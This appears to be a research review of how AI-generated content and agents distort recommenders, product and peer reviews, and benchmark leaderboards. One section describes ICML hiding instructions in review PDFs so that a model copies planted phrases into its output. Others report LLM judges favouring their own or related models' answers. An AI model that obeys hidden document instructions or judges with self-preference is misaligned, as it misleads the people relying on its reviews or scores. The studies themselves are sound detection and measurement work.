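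Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested how well nine recommenders predicted which new forums Moltbook agents would join, using the activity of nearly 80,000 agents with at least five posts or comments each. With ten suggestions per agent, recommending the most popular forums to everyone found 2.3% of the forums agents joined, and the best method found 2.4%. A standard method that learns a profile of each user found only 1.5% and did even worse on the most active agents, for which it had the most data. The agents' descriptions of their own personas were almost useless for prediction.

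The low scores partly reflect sparse data, but the results suggest these agents have little individual taste for a recommender to learn. Li and colleagues think this may be because many agents run on the same models and keep little memory between sessions. They warn that such agents could pollute the training data of human platforms. If agents mostly choose what others have chosen, their clicks would make popular items look even more popular.

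Unreliable agents can also damage a click model. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict upvotes on Moltbook. They grouped agents by signals such as reputation and a verified email address, then gradually replaced high-scoring agents in the training data with low-scoring ones. When low-scoring agents made up half of the data, the model's AUC had fallen from 0.640 to 0.586. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen upvoted post above one without an upvote, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The experiment compared two groups of agents, not agents with people.

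Operators may find it easier to tell AI clicks from human clicks than AI text from human text, because they can observe how a visitor behaves. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the people. Wang's classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. However, the test took place on a purpose-built website, and developers could make their agents behave more like people.

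Discarding every agent click would also discard evidence of real demand. If someone asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $100, the purchase reflects that person's need and budget, even if the agent chose the brand. A shop could count the purchase fully as evidence of demand for running shoes but give it less weight as evidence that people like the brand, though it would have to guess how much less. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that an outside observer cannot tell from a single action whether an agent chose for itself or followed a private instruction.

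### Which descriptions agents choose

If agents chose as people do, their clicks would do little harm to the log. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether they do, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a human-written description and descriptions by five models. The same five models then had to recommend one of two options that differed only in who had written the description. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and gave some of the same choices to human research assistants, who were not told who had written each description.

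| Item | GPT-4 text chosen by people | GPT-4 text chosen by models | GPT-3.5 text chosen by people | GPT-3.5 text chosen by models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models chose AI-written text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons, and by far the most for products. In the product test, which is the most relevant to shopping, GPT-4 extracted a list of features from each human-written description, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list, which kept the facts roughly the same. For films, the models received only the title and year, so their summaries may have differed in content as well as style.

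The human figures are the weak part of the study. Only 13 assistants took part, six for each type of item. They could also say they had no preference, while the models were told to pick one, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable. The 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the gaps of 11 to 17 points elsewhere are less certain.

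Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Llama 3.1 did so in 73% of its product choices. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this from favouring either author, but it pulls the result towards 50%, which can hide part of a real preference.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether the models favoured their own writing in particular. After adjusting for how attractive each model's text was to the others and how much each model favoured AI text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the effect may be zero. The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a ten-point premium. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

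If AI agents share a preference for AI-written text, they distort a recommender's log more than if each model favoured only its own, because agents from different companies all push the log in the same direction. With separate preferences, their choices would partly cancel out. Suppose people choose the AI version of a product 36% of the time and agents choose it 89% of the time, as in the table. If agents made a quarter of the choices, the AI version's share of the log would be 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 89%, or about 49%. A developer would conclude that customers were indifferent, although the human customers preferred the human version.

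This calculation is only an illustration, because the models that Laurito and colleagues tested are now old. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents' choices differ between providers and change when a provider upgrades its model. An upgrade could therefore suddenly change the data in a shop's log, even if what people want stays the same.

### How Deezer separates AI music

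Deezer runs the most complete known system for separating AI-generated from human-made music in a recommender. The company describes it in its own announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Since early 2025, a detector has checked tracks for signatures that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in their output. Deezer says the detector can also recognise some generators without having trained on their music. The policy covers only fully AI-generated tracks, not songs of mixed human and AI authorship.

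Deezer has used the results to label AI-generated albums since June 2025, and has tagged more than 14 million of them. It also excludes AI tracks from algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. This had affected more than 42 million tracks by August 2026. Listeners can still find these tracks by searching. In October 2026, the company announced a toggle that will let each user hide AI tracks, albums and the related artists from search results too, due before the end of the year.

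The service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet AI music accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams. Removing AI tracks from recommendations probably contributes to this difference, but listeners may also have little interest in AI music, and new uploads of any kind have to compete with decades of existing music.

Deezer could separate these explanations by leaving AI tracks in the recommendations of a random group of listeners, then comparing how often they and everyone else skipped or saved songs. No such comparison was found. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to present AI music as a serious problem.

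A detector's mistake can hurt a musician badly, because Deezer stops recommending the flagged song. If 90,000 human-made tracks also arrived each day and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, 900 would lose their recommendations daily. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a track that Deezer never recommends gets few plays, and the low play count in the log then looks like a lack of demand.

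### Fraud and AI origin

Deezer's strongest argument concerns fraud. Streaming services pay royalties based on a track's play count, so fraudsters upload music and use bots to play it. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Bot plays also distort recommendations, since a recommender that trains on them learns to promote songs that listeners didn't choose.

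This is an argument against fake plays, whether a person or an AI made the music. Deezer already withholds royalties when it detects manipulated streams, and it doesn't need an AI-music detector to do so. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that in July 2026 the company also promised to remove AI tracks directly linked to fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months.

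AI origin may still help to find fraud, because generators make it easy to spread bot plays over thousands of songs. But the 85% is a share of streams, not tracks. A small number of heavily manipulated tracks could account for most of those streams, while the majority of AI uploads might be legitimate and rarely played. The figure doesn't measure how many uploaders cheat, so it cannot justify treating every AI track as a probable fraud.

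An argument against AI origin itself has to be based on the plays that aren't fraudulent. If 85% of AI streams are fraudulent, the genuine ones make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. They take some money from human musicians because the service divides a shared pool of royalties, and Deezer gives this as a reason for removing AI tracks from recommendations. Many listeners also want to know or control whether they hear AI music. These are reasons to label AI tracks, offer a toggle to hide them, or change the payment rules, but they don't show that AI tracks make recommendations worse for a listener who enjoys them.

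Other services have set different rules. Bandcamp bans AI-generated tracks and Tidal pays nothing for them, according to Paste Magazine. Tidal's rule removes the financial motive for fraud with AI tracks without hiding the music, but it also leaves honest uploaders unpaid.

### Pinterest's adjustable feed

Pinterest's "tuner" lists categories in which AI images are common and lets users ask to see less AI content in any of them. This is reweighting, since it reduces the number of AI images in a feed but may not remove them all. Someone planning a kitchen could choose to see fewer AI pictures of interiors, which may show rooms that no one could build, and still keep AI images in another category.

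Pinterest staff have argued that AI images can be useful. In *Detection and Measurement of Near-Policy-Violating Content in Online Platforms*, Ordorica, Kiyantseva and colleagues describe an in-house classifier that identifies images likely to be AI-made. They measured how much low-quality material people see, both with and without counting AI origin as a sign of low quality, because AI images can give people ideas for home decor, hairstyles or nail art. They think borderline content should be handled through personalisation rather than filtering.

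A mistake by the classifier should do less harm under the tuner than under Deezer's policy. A photographer whose picture Pinterest mistakes for AI would lose reach only among users who had chosen to see fewer AI images in that category. The tuner's settings also indicate users' tastes more clearly than clicks do, because users state their preferences directly instead of reacting to whatever the system shows them.

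We don't know how well the tuner works. We found no published error rates for it, and no figures on how many people use it or how much AI content it removes from their feeds. We also don't know whether it uses the classifier that Ordorica and colleagues describe.

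## How do AI-written reviews change ratings and decisions?

Shoppers and conference organisers rely on reviews because each is supposed to report the reviewer's own judgement. On shopping sites, the main harm comes from reviews by people who never used the product, and AI makes these cheaper to produce. In scientific peer review, AI-assisted reviews give weak papers slightly higher scores. But when one conference banned AI use in reviews of randomly chosen papers, it accepted almost the same share of those papers as of the rest. Reviews written entirely by a model are a bigger concern, because models separate good papers from bad less sharply than people do.

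### Spotting AI-written product reviews

Neither shoppers nor general-purpose chatbots can reliably recognise a carefully prompted AI review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 human-written reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and had OpenAI's o1 model write another 25. The prompt asked for uneven lengths, slang and about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

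In the first of three studies, 288 people in the UK judged all 50 reviews. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They called most reviews real, so they recognised 66% of the human-written ones but only 36% of the AI-written ones.

The second study tested seven leading models of early 2025 on the same reviews, three times each. None scored above 50%. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and o1 detected only one of its own fakes in 75 attempts.

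The third study examined which features misled people and which misled the models. People distrusted praise, so they were more likely to judge a review fake if it had a high star rating, whether a person or an AI had written it. This makes AI-written negative reviews, which a competitor might post, especially hard for people to catch. The models tended to classify longer reviews as genuine.

The test used only 50 reviews, one product category and one model to write the fakes, so the exact percentages could easily change in another test. The finding also doesn't extend to detectors trained for the task. Meng and colleagues cite work by Salminen and colleagues (2022) in which a purpose-trained detector performed well on fake reviews that people struggled to identify. They also cite Kovács (2024) and Wu and colleagues (2025), whose results suggest that such detectors may fail when the model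 that wrote the text is unknown. The Amazon reviews were also short, averaging 30 words, with a tenth under four words, which gives any detector very little text to analyze.

### Origin and honesty

In these studies, "real" means human-written and "fake" means AI-written. A shopper has more reason to care whether the reviewer actually used the product, which is a separate question:

| | Genuine experience | No genuine experience |
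| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | A buyer describes a kettle after a month of use | A paid writer praises a kettle without ever having used it |
| AI-written | A buyer gives a model some notes and posts the result | A seller has a model invent 200 happy customers |

An AI detector estimates whether a model wrote a review (the rows of this table), but shoppers need to know whether the review is honest (the columns). Filtering with even a perfect detector would remove reviews from honest buyers who used a model and keep fake reviews that paid writers wrote themselves.

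UK and US rules on fake reviews mostly depend on whether the reviewer's experience was real. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake consumer reviews since April 2025, and defines them as reviews that claim to reflect a person's genuine experience but don't. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in effect since October 2024, prohibits reviews by people who don't exist or who had no experience of the product, and the commission gave AI-generated reviews as an example. Neither stops a buyer from using AI to describe a real experience.

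Purchase verification, which checks that the reviewer bought the product, also targets the right-hand column. Meng and colleagues argue that review systems without trustworthy verification are now open to automated fraud. They did not test verification, but the economic reasoning is strong. A seller can generate 200 reviews for almost nothing, but would need 200 purchases to get them verified.

Purchase verification is imperfect. A seller can secretly refund buyers who leave five stars, and a person who received a product as a gift can't prove a purchase. A site could therefore give unverified reviews less weight instead of deleting them.

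Fake reviews change ratings most for products with few genuine reviews, such as new or obscure ones. Suppose a seller adds ten fake five-star reviews. A product with five genuine reviews averaging 3.4 stars rises to 4.5, while one with 500 genuine reviews at the same average stays at 3.4.

The available figures on harm don't isolate the effect of AI-written reviews. Meng and colleagues cite research for the UK government which estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was fake, whether written by a person or by AI. They also cite an official estimate that misleading endorsements and hidden fees together cost UK consumers over £2.2 billion a year, but it doesn't separate out the cost of fake reviews. Earlier studies they cite found that reviews influence purchases, but Meng and colleagues didn't measure ratings or sales in their own experiments.

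### How many peer reviews are AI-written?

Scientific conferences offer better data, because some publish their reviews and scores. At the large machine learning conferences, three or four researchers usually score each paper. An area chair then weighs their reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper.

One of these conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025), Emi reported that Pangram's detector had classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. At 21%, that implies a total of roughly 76,000 reviews. The detector found some AI involvement in more than half of them.

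Pangram sells the detector and urged conferences to adopt such tools, so it benefits from a high figure. However, when Pangram checked reviews for ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, the detector classified none of them as fully AI-generated.

Mixed authorship is a more serious problem for the 21% figure. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can recognise such use. They had models polish human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier without changing the content. In the harder of their two test sets, the Pangram and GPTZero detectors labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews as AI-generated.

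Careful polishing could therefore explain only about two of the 21 percentage points, even if every other reviewer had done it. Two other practices could explain more:

- **Careless polishing.** When reviewers attach the paper, set a generous word limit or don't tell the model to preserve the content, it sometimes adds points of its own. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews as AI-generated.
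- **Expanding notes.** Saha and colleagues also had models expand the main points of a human review into a full one. Pangram labelled 93% of these as AI-generated, although the main judgements came from a person.

The 21% is therefore better read as the share of reviews in which a model produced most of the wording. It doesn't measure how many reviewers let the model judge the paper.

The distinction matters when conferences punish reviewers. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If all of them had been polished with AI, a 3% error rate would have led to about 2,250 false accusations. After concerns about its 2026 reviews, ICLR used detectors only to select cases for area chairs to check. As with product reviews, its penalties depend on what is wrong with a review and not just on who wrote it, and ICLR said they would apply to very poor reviews,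 such as those with false claims or invented references.

### Are AI-assisted reviews more lenient?

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers. But reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, and they may review different papers.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined the second possibility with over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. They estimated the share of AI text in each document from its word frequencies, and called a document AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. These were the average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10:

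| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but they seemed especially kind to AI-assisted ones. To measure this extra leniency, Sharma and colleagues fitted the following model:

score = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃PR + subject area

P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and R is 1 for an AI-assisted review; otherwise each is 0. The coefficient β₃, the extra leniency, was 0.38 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.53), but this estimate still comes from comparing different papers, which may differ in quality.

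Among the 10,945 papers that received both kinds of review, AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than human reviews did, and human papers 0.24 points higher. In this same-paper comparison, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers shrank to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

Their explanation is that averaging over all papers makes leniency towards weak papers look like favouritism towards AI text. AI-assisted reviews are most lenient towards weak papers, scoring them 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. AI-assisted papers are also more often weak. They made up 6.2% of papers that another human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, but only 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

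This explanation is probably right, but the data can't rule out a small preference. When Sharma and colleagues fitted the model separately at each level of quality, they found about 0.5 points of extra leniency for papers in the middle range. The comparison within papers showed no significant effect in that range, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers there.

The general leniency of about a quarter of a point remains when reviews of the same paper are compared. AI still may not be the cause, because this comparison doesn't remove differences between reviewers. A rushed or less expert reviewer may be both more generous and more likely to use a model.

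AI-assisted reviews also matched ICLR's final decision less often than human reviews did (73.8% versus 77.7%). When they disagreed with the decision on a borderline paper, they had usually recommended acceptance.

Area chairs also use AI. Sharma and colleagues found signs of it in up to 49% of the summaries that area chairs wrote to justify their recommendations in 2025. Among papers with similar scores, those with an AI-assisted summary were more likely to be accepted. The estimated effect would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%. Area chairs don't seem to be copying the model's verdict, because GPT-4o accepted only 19% of papers when it wrote the summaries itself, compared with an actual acceptance rate of 47%. They may be more willing to let a model write up an acceptance than a rejection, because they expect authors to dispute rejections.

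### When a model writes the whole review

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences to see how a model scores them without a person involved. GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR paper a 6 or 7, regardless of quality.

Such scores do more damage than ordinary leniency because a reviewer who gives every paper a 6 brings the papers' averages closer together, whereas reviewers who all added half a point would leave the order unchanged. Suppose a weak paper has scores of 3, 3 and 5 and a strong one has 6, 8 and 8. If a model's 6 replaces one of the 3s and one of the 8s, the gap between the averages falls from 3.7 points to 2.0, and the remaining reviewers' mistakes can more easily reverse the order.

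GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones do better. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three models on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third chosen for talks, which ICLR reserves for a small group of accepted papers. These were the median scores:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
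| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human average | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none distinguished papers accepted as talks from those accepted as posters. The models also never gave the lowest or highest possible score, though some human reviewers did.

The comparison favours the human reviewers, because ICLR based its decisions partly on their scores. If the models had recognised good papers that the human reviewers missed, the test would have counted this against the models. The human figures are also averages over several reviewers, while each model reviewed each paper only once. The results show that these models don't reproduce human decisions, but not that the models' judgement is worse.

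Because Gemini gives higher scores, a paper reviewed with it could gain two points over one reviewed with Claude if both reviewers accepted the model's score. A conference can't correct for this unless it knows which model each reviewer used.

### ICML's two policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to separate reviewing with AI from reviewing without it in 2026. It had banned reviewers from using AI the year before, but its organisers found opinion divided. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe two small surveys of past reviewers in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. Around half said they would require a ban on AI use in reviews of their own papers.

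ICML therefore offered two policies. Policy A prohibited AI at every stage of reviewing, apart from ordinary tools such as spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require Policy A for their papers, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. Anyone who required Policy A also had to be willing to review under it.

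According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), authors required the ban (Policy A) for 29% of main-track papers. Only 16% of reviewers preferred the ban, but another 50% accepted either policy, which gave ICML enough reviewers to enforce the authors' choice. ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who had strongly preferred Policy B.

### The hidden phrases

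To catch reviewers who broke the ban, ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent them. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, had developed the method, which worked like this:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any model to include both phrases in its review.
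3. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases usually came along.
4. The organisers searched the reviews for both phrases. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the conference because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

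ICML's heaviest penalty was rejecting papers. It requires each submission to name one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. If that person broke the ban, ICML rejected the submission. It rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions, including some that already had a full set of reviews. The penalty also affected co-authors, who may not have known about the violation.

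Agarwal and colleagues first announced that all 506 reviewers who broke the ban were reciprocal reviewers of the rejected papers. A correction on 26 March lowered that number to 398. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so there was no paper to reject. There were more rejected papers than reciprocal reviewers because some people were reciprocal reviewers for more than one paper.

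### Why false alarms were rare

A false alarm would require a reviewer to write both phrases by coincidence. Suppose a review written without AI happens to contain k of the N phrases in the dictionary. Because the organisers drew the paper's two phrases at random, the probability that both are among those k is:

P = k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With N = 170,000 and an illustrative k = 8, the probability is about 1 in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, the chance of any false alarm would be about 0.0001, the same figure ICML calculated.

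This protection does not depend on how a person writes. An ordinary detector may repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles a model's, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to include two randomly drawn phrases by chance. Rao and colleagues designed the test so that it needs no assumptions about human-written reviews.

The phrases are weaker evidence of how the reviewer used the model. Someone who wrote an honest assessment, then uploaded it with the PDF for polishing, could also have triggered them. That still broke Policy A. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

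### Why most violations escaped

The method works only if the reviewer gives the model the marked PDF, the model follows the hidden instruction and the reviewer leaves both phrases in the text. In ICML's tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But the method was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could have searched for the instruction or reworded the output. The method would also miss a reviewer who used a model to polish a draft without uploading the paper.

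Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously after the conference, excluding those ICML had already caught breaking the ban on AI use. Of the 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using AI. ICML had caught 506 reviewers, about 4.6% of the roughly 11,000 under the ban. If the survey is representative, the phrases exposed about one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban. The true share could be lower, since some respondents may have hidden their AI use even in an anonymous survey.

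The same test on reviews under Policy B supports this. It flagged only 2.9% of those reviews, although 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under that policy said they had used AI. Many had probably used it only for tasks that would not put the phrases in their reviews.

An ordinary detector would catch more AI use, but its flag on an individual review is much weaker proof than two random phrases, so it couldn't support the same penalties. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews and estimated that it would classify only 52% of those for Policy A papers as human-written, which suggests even more AI use than reviewers admitted. Pangram also misses light use. In tests by Saha and colleagues, it classified 75% of AI-polished reviews as human-written.

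Policy B was no easier to enforce. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under it reported at least one prohibited use, such as asking a model for criticisms or having it draft part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed.

### Did the ban change decisions?

ICML also ran an experiment to separate the effect of AI from differences between reviewers. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed Policy B and switched a random 10% to Policy A.

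| Outcome | Switched to the ban | Limited AI use allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The only clear difference in the table is that reviews were 7% longer where ICML allowed AI. Area chairs also rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but half of that difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Even so, 76% of the reviewers who had used AI said it improved their reviews.

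In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned one of two policies to 1,920 reviewers who had agreed to either. For the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071).

These results measure the effect of the ban, which not everyone obeyed. If only some reviewers changed their behaviour because of it, the effect of AI use on those reviewers could be larger than the average difference. Dividing the interval by the share of reviewers who changed gives a rough limit on that effect. In the survey, AI use was 69 percentage points lower under the ban, so the effect would be at most about 0.1 points in either direction. In the Pangram sample, the share of reviews with signs of AI was only 13 percentage points lower, so an effect of half a point could have gone unnoticed. The survey is probably the better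 guide, because a detector misses people who use AI only to understand a paper.

The experiment gives little reason to expect that banning limited AI use will change which papers a conference accepts. Both policies prohibited fully AI-generated reviews, so the experiment doesn't show whether those are harmless. Authors may also want a human reviewer for reasons that scores don't measure, such as keeping an unpublished paper out of a chatbot.

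NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to control AI use more directly. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI or with access to one of two versions of a model built into the reviewing site. One version gives them minimal guidance, and the other gives them more structured instructions. Reviewers could still open another chatbot in a separate window, so the design depends partly on their honesty.

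## How does AI output contaminate leaderboards and benchmarks?

AI output can distort a leaderboard in two ways. An AI system can compete on a leaderboard meant for people, as happened on one for security researchers in 2025. AI can also be part of the test itself, for example when a model writes the questions or grades the answers. On leaderboards that rank AI models, using a model this way mostly helps that model and models related to it. Whether the judge and the competitor are related therefore matters more than whether a person or an AI made each part of the test.

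### An AI at the top of HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws in their software. Its leaderboards rank researchers by reputation points, which depend on the number and complexity of the flaws they find.

In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW, built by a startup of the same name, was at the top of the US board. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the reported flaws and acknowledged another 303, and 158 reports were still waiting for a decision. Most of the rest were duplicates of earlier reports (208) or merely "informative" (209).

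Volume helped XBOW more than severity did. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. Still, the companies rated a third of XBOW's reports from the previous 90 days as high or critical severity.

People helped choose the targets, and XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools.

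### What the HackerOne split measures

On 5 August 2025, HackerOne announced that its leaderboard would list individual researchers separately from "AI-powered collectives". Its *Hacking in the Age of AI* describes the change as a way to recognise what people contribute alongside bots, which suggests that the new listing separates humans from AI.

Prins, however, told CyberScoop that XBOW was a company with several people and venture funding behind it, whereas using AI was "not unique" because many hackers had it in their toolkit. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, written before the split, Prins had urged every security researcher to use AI. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, summarised by HEAL Security, 67% of researchers said they used AI or automation tools.

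The individual board therefore measures what one person can achieve with whatever tools they choose, so it doesn't show how good people are without AI. It is still fairer than before because lone researchers no longer compete with funded companies. HackerOne can also run it without a detector by sorting accounts according to who operates them. A person who runs an autonomous bot alone is harder to classify, and the announcement doesn't say which list they belong on.

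The Node.js project, which maintains widely used software for running JavaScript, chose a different remedy for its bug bounty programme on HackerOne. The programme was flooded with poor reports, a problem related to the one leaderboards face. Node.js's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* says the team received over 30 reports in a month, more than it could handle. It now accepts reports only from researchers whose Signal score, which reflects how often their past reports were valid, is at least 1.0.

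This rule filters by track record, regardless of AI use. It works equally well against careless people and careless bots, but it also shuts out newcomers, who have no track record. Since February 2026, newcomers have had to contact the project through Slack instead.

### When a model judges its own answers

On leaderboards that rank AI models, the entries are supposed to come from AI, so the concern is how they are scored. Many benchmarks ask questions that have no single correct answer. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model, which reads two answers and picks the better one. A competitor's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark with 805 questions, works this way.

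Judge models may overrate their own answers, the same self-preference that Druck and Smith suspected in chatbots. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. If a model's answers are better than a rival's 70% of the time, the model would pick its own 70% of the time even if it judged perfectly.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to distinguish legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse.

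Even the harmful kind may not be favouritism. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly.
2. Ask the judge to choose between the two answers, and record the probability that it picks its own.
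3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer, and ask the judge again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and 19.3 points of that remained after the control, but this result comes from only 50 questions.

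Self-preference therefore exists in some models, but studies without such a control have probably exaggerated it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know who had written what, though authorship labels shifted the scores.

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and found that more capable models often showed stronger self-preference, so choosing the strongest judge may not solve the problem. Having the judge compare several qualities separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, two other models decided which answers were equally good, and human experts who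 checked a set of deliberately difficult cases agreed with about 80% of those decisions.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Barring a model from judging its own answers does not remove all favouritism from a benchmark, because judges also favour models from the same family, meaning models that one developer has built along similar lines. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four model families answered 194 prompts and then judged every pair of answers. Each family's judge was larger or smaller than the model that wrote the family's answers, so no judge saw its own text.

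The table shows how often each family's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Family | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 percentage points on average. The comparison is fair because only the judge changes within each row. Testing whether the Qwen judge gives Qwen more wins than it gives other families would mix bias with quality. That test makes Qwen's judge look very biased and Yi's look neutral only because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

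Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to that judge per token (a word or part of a word), and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. As with the perplexity explanation for source bias in search, this is a correlation and doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect.

### How a small bias reverses two models

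A bias of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on a typical leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten.

Suppose unrelated judges give model A a win rate of 51% and model B a win rate of 50%, both against the same reference model. If a single judge from B's model family replaces them, B's win rate rises to 56.7% and B takes the lead. Even if only one judge in five is related to B, B gains 6.7 / 5 ≈ 1.3 points and finishes at 51.3%, still ahead of A.

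In general, the order reverses when the share of related judges multiplied by their bias exceeds the real gap. Here, any share above 15% is enough. Adding questions would reduce random error but not this bias, so a larger benchmark would only make the wrong order look more certain.

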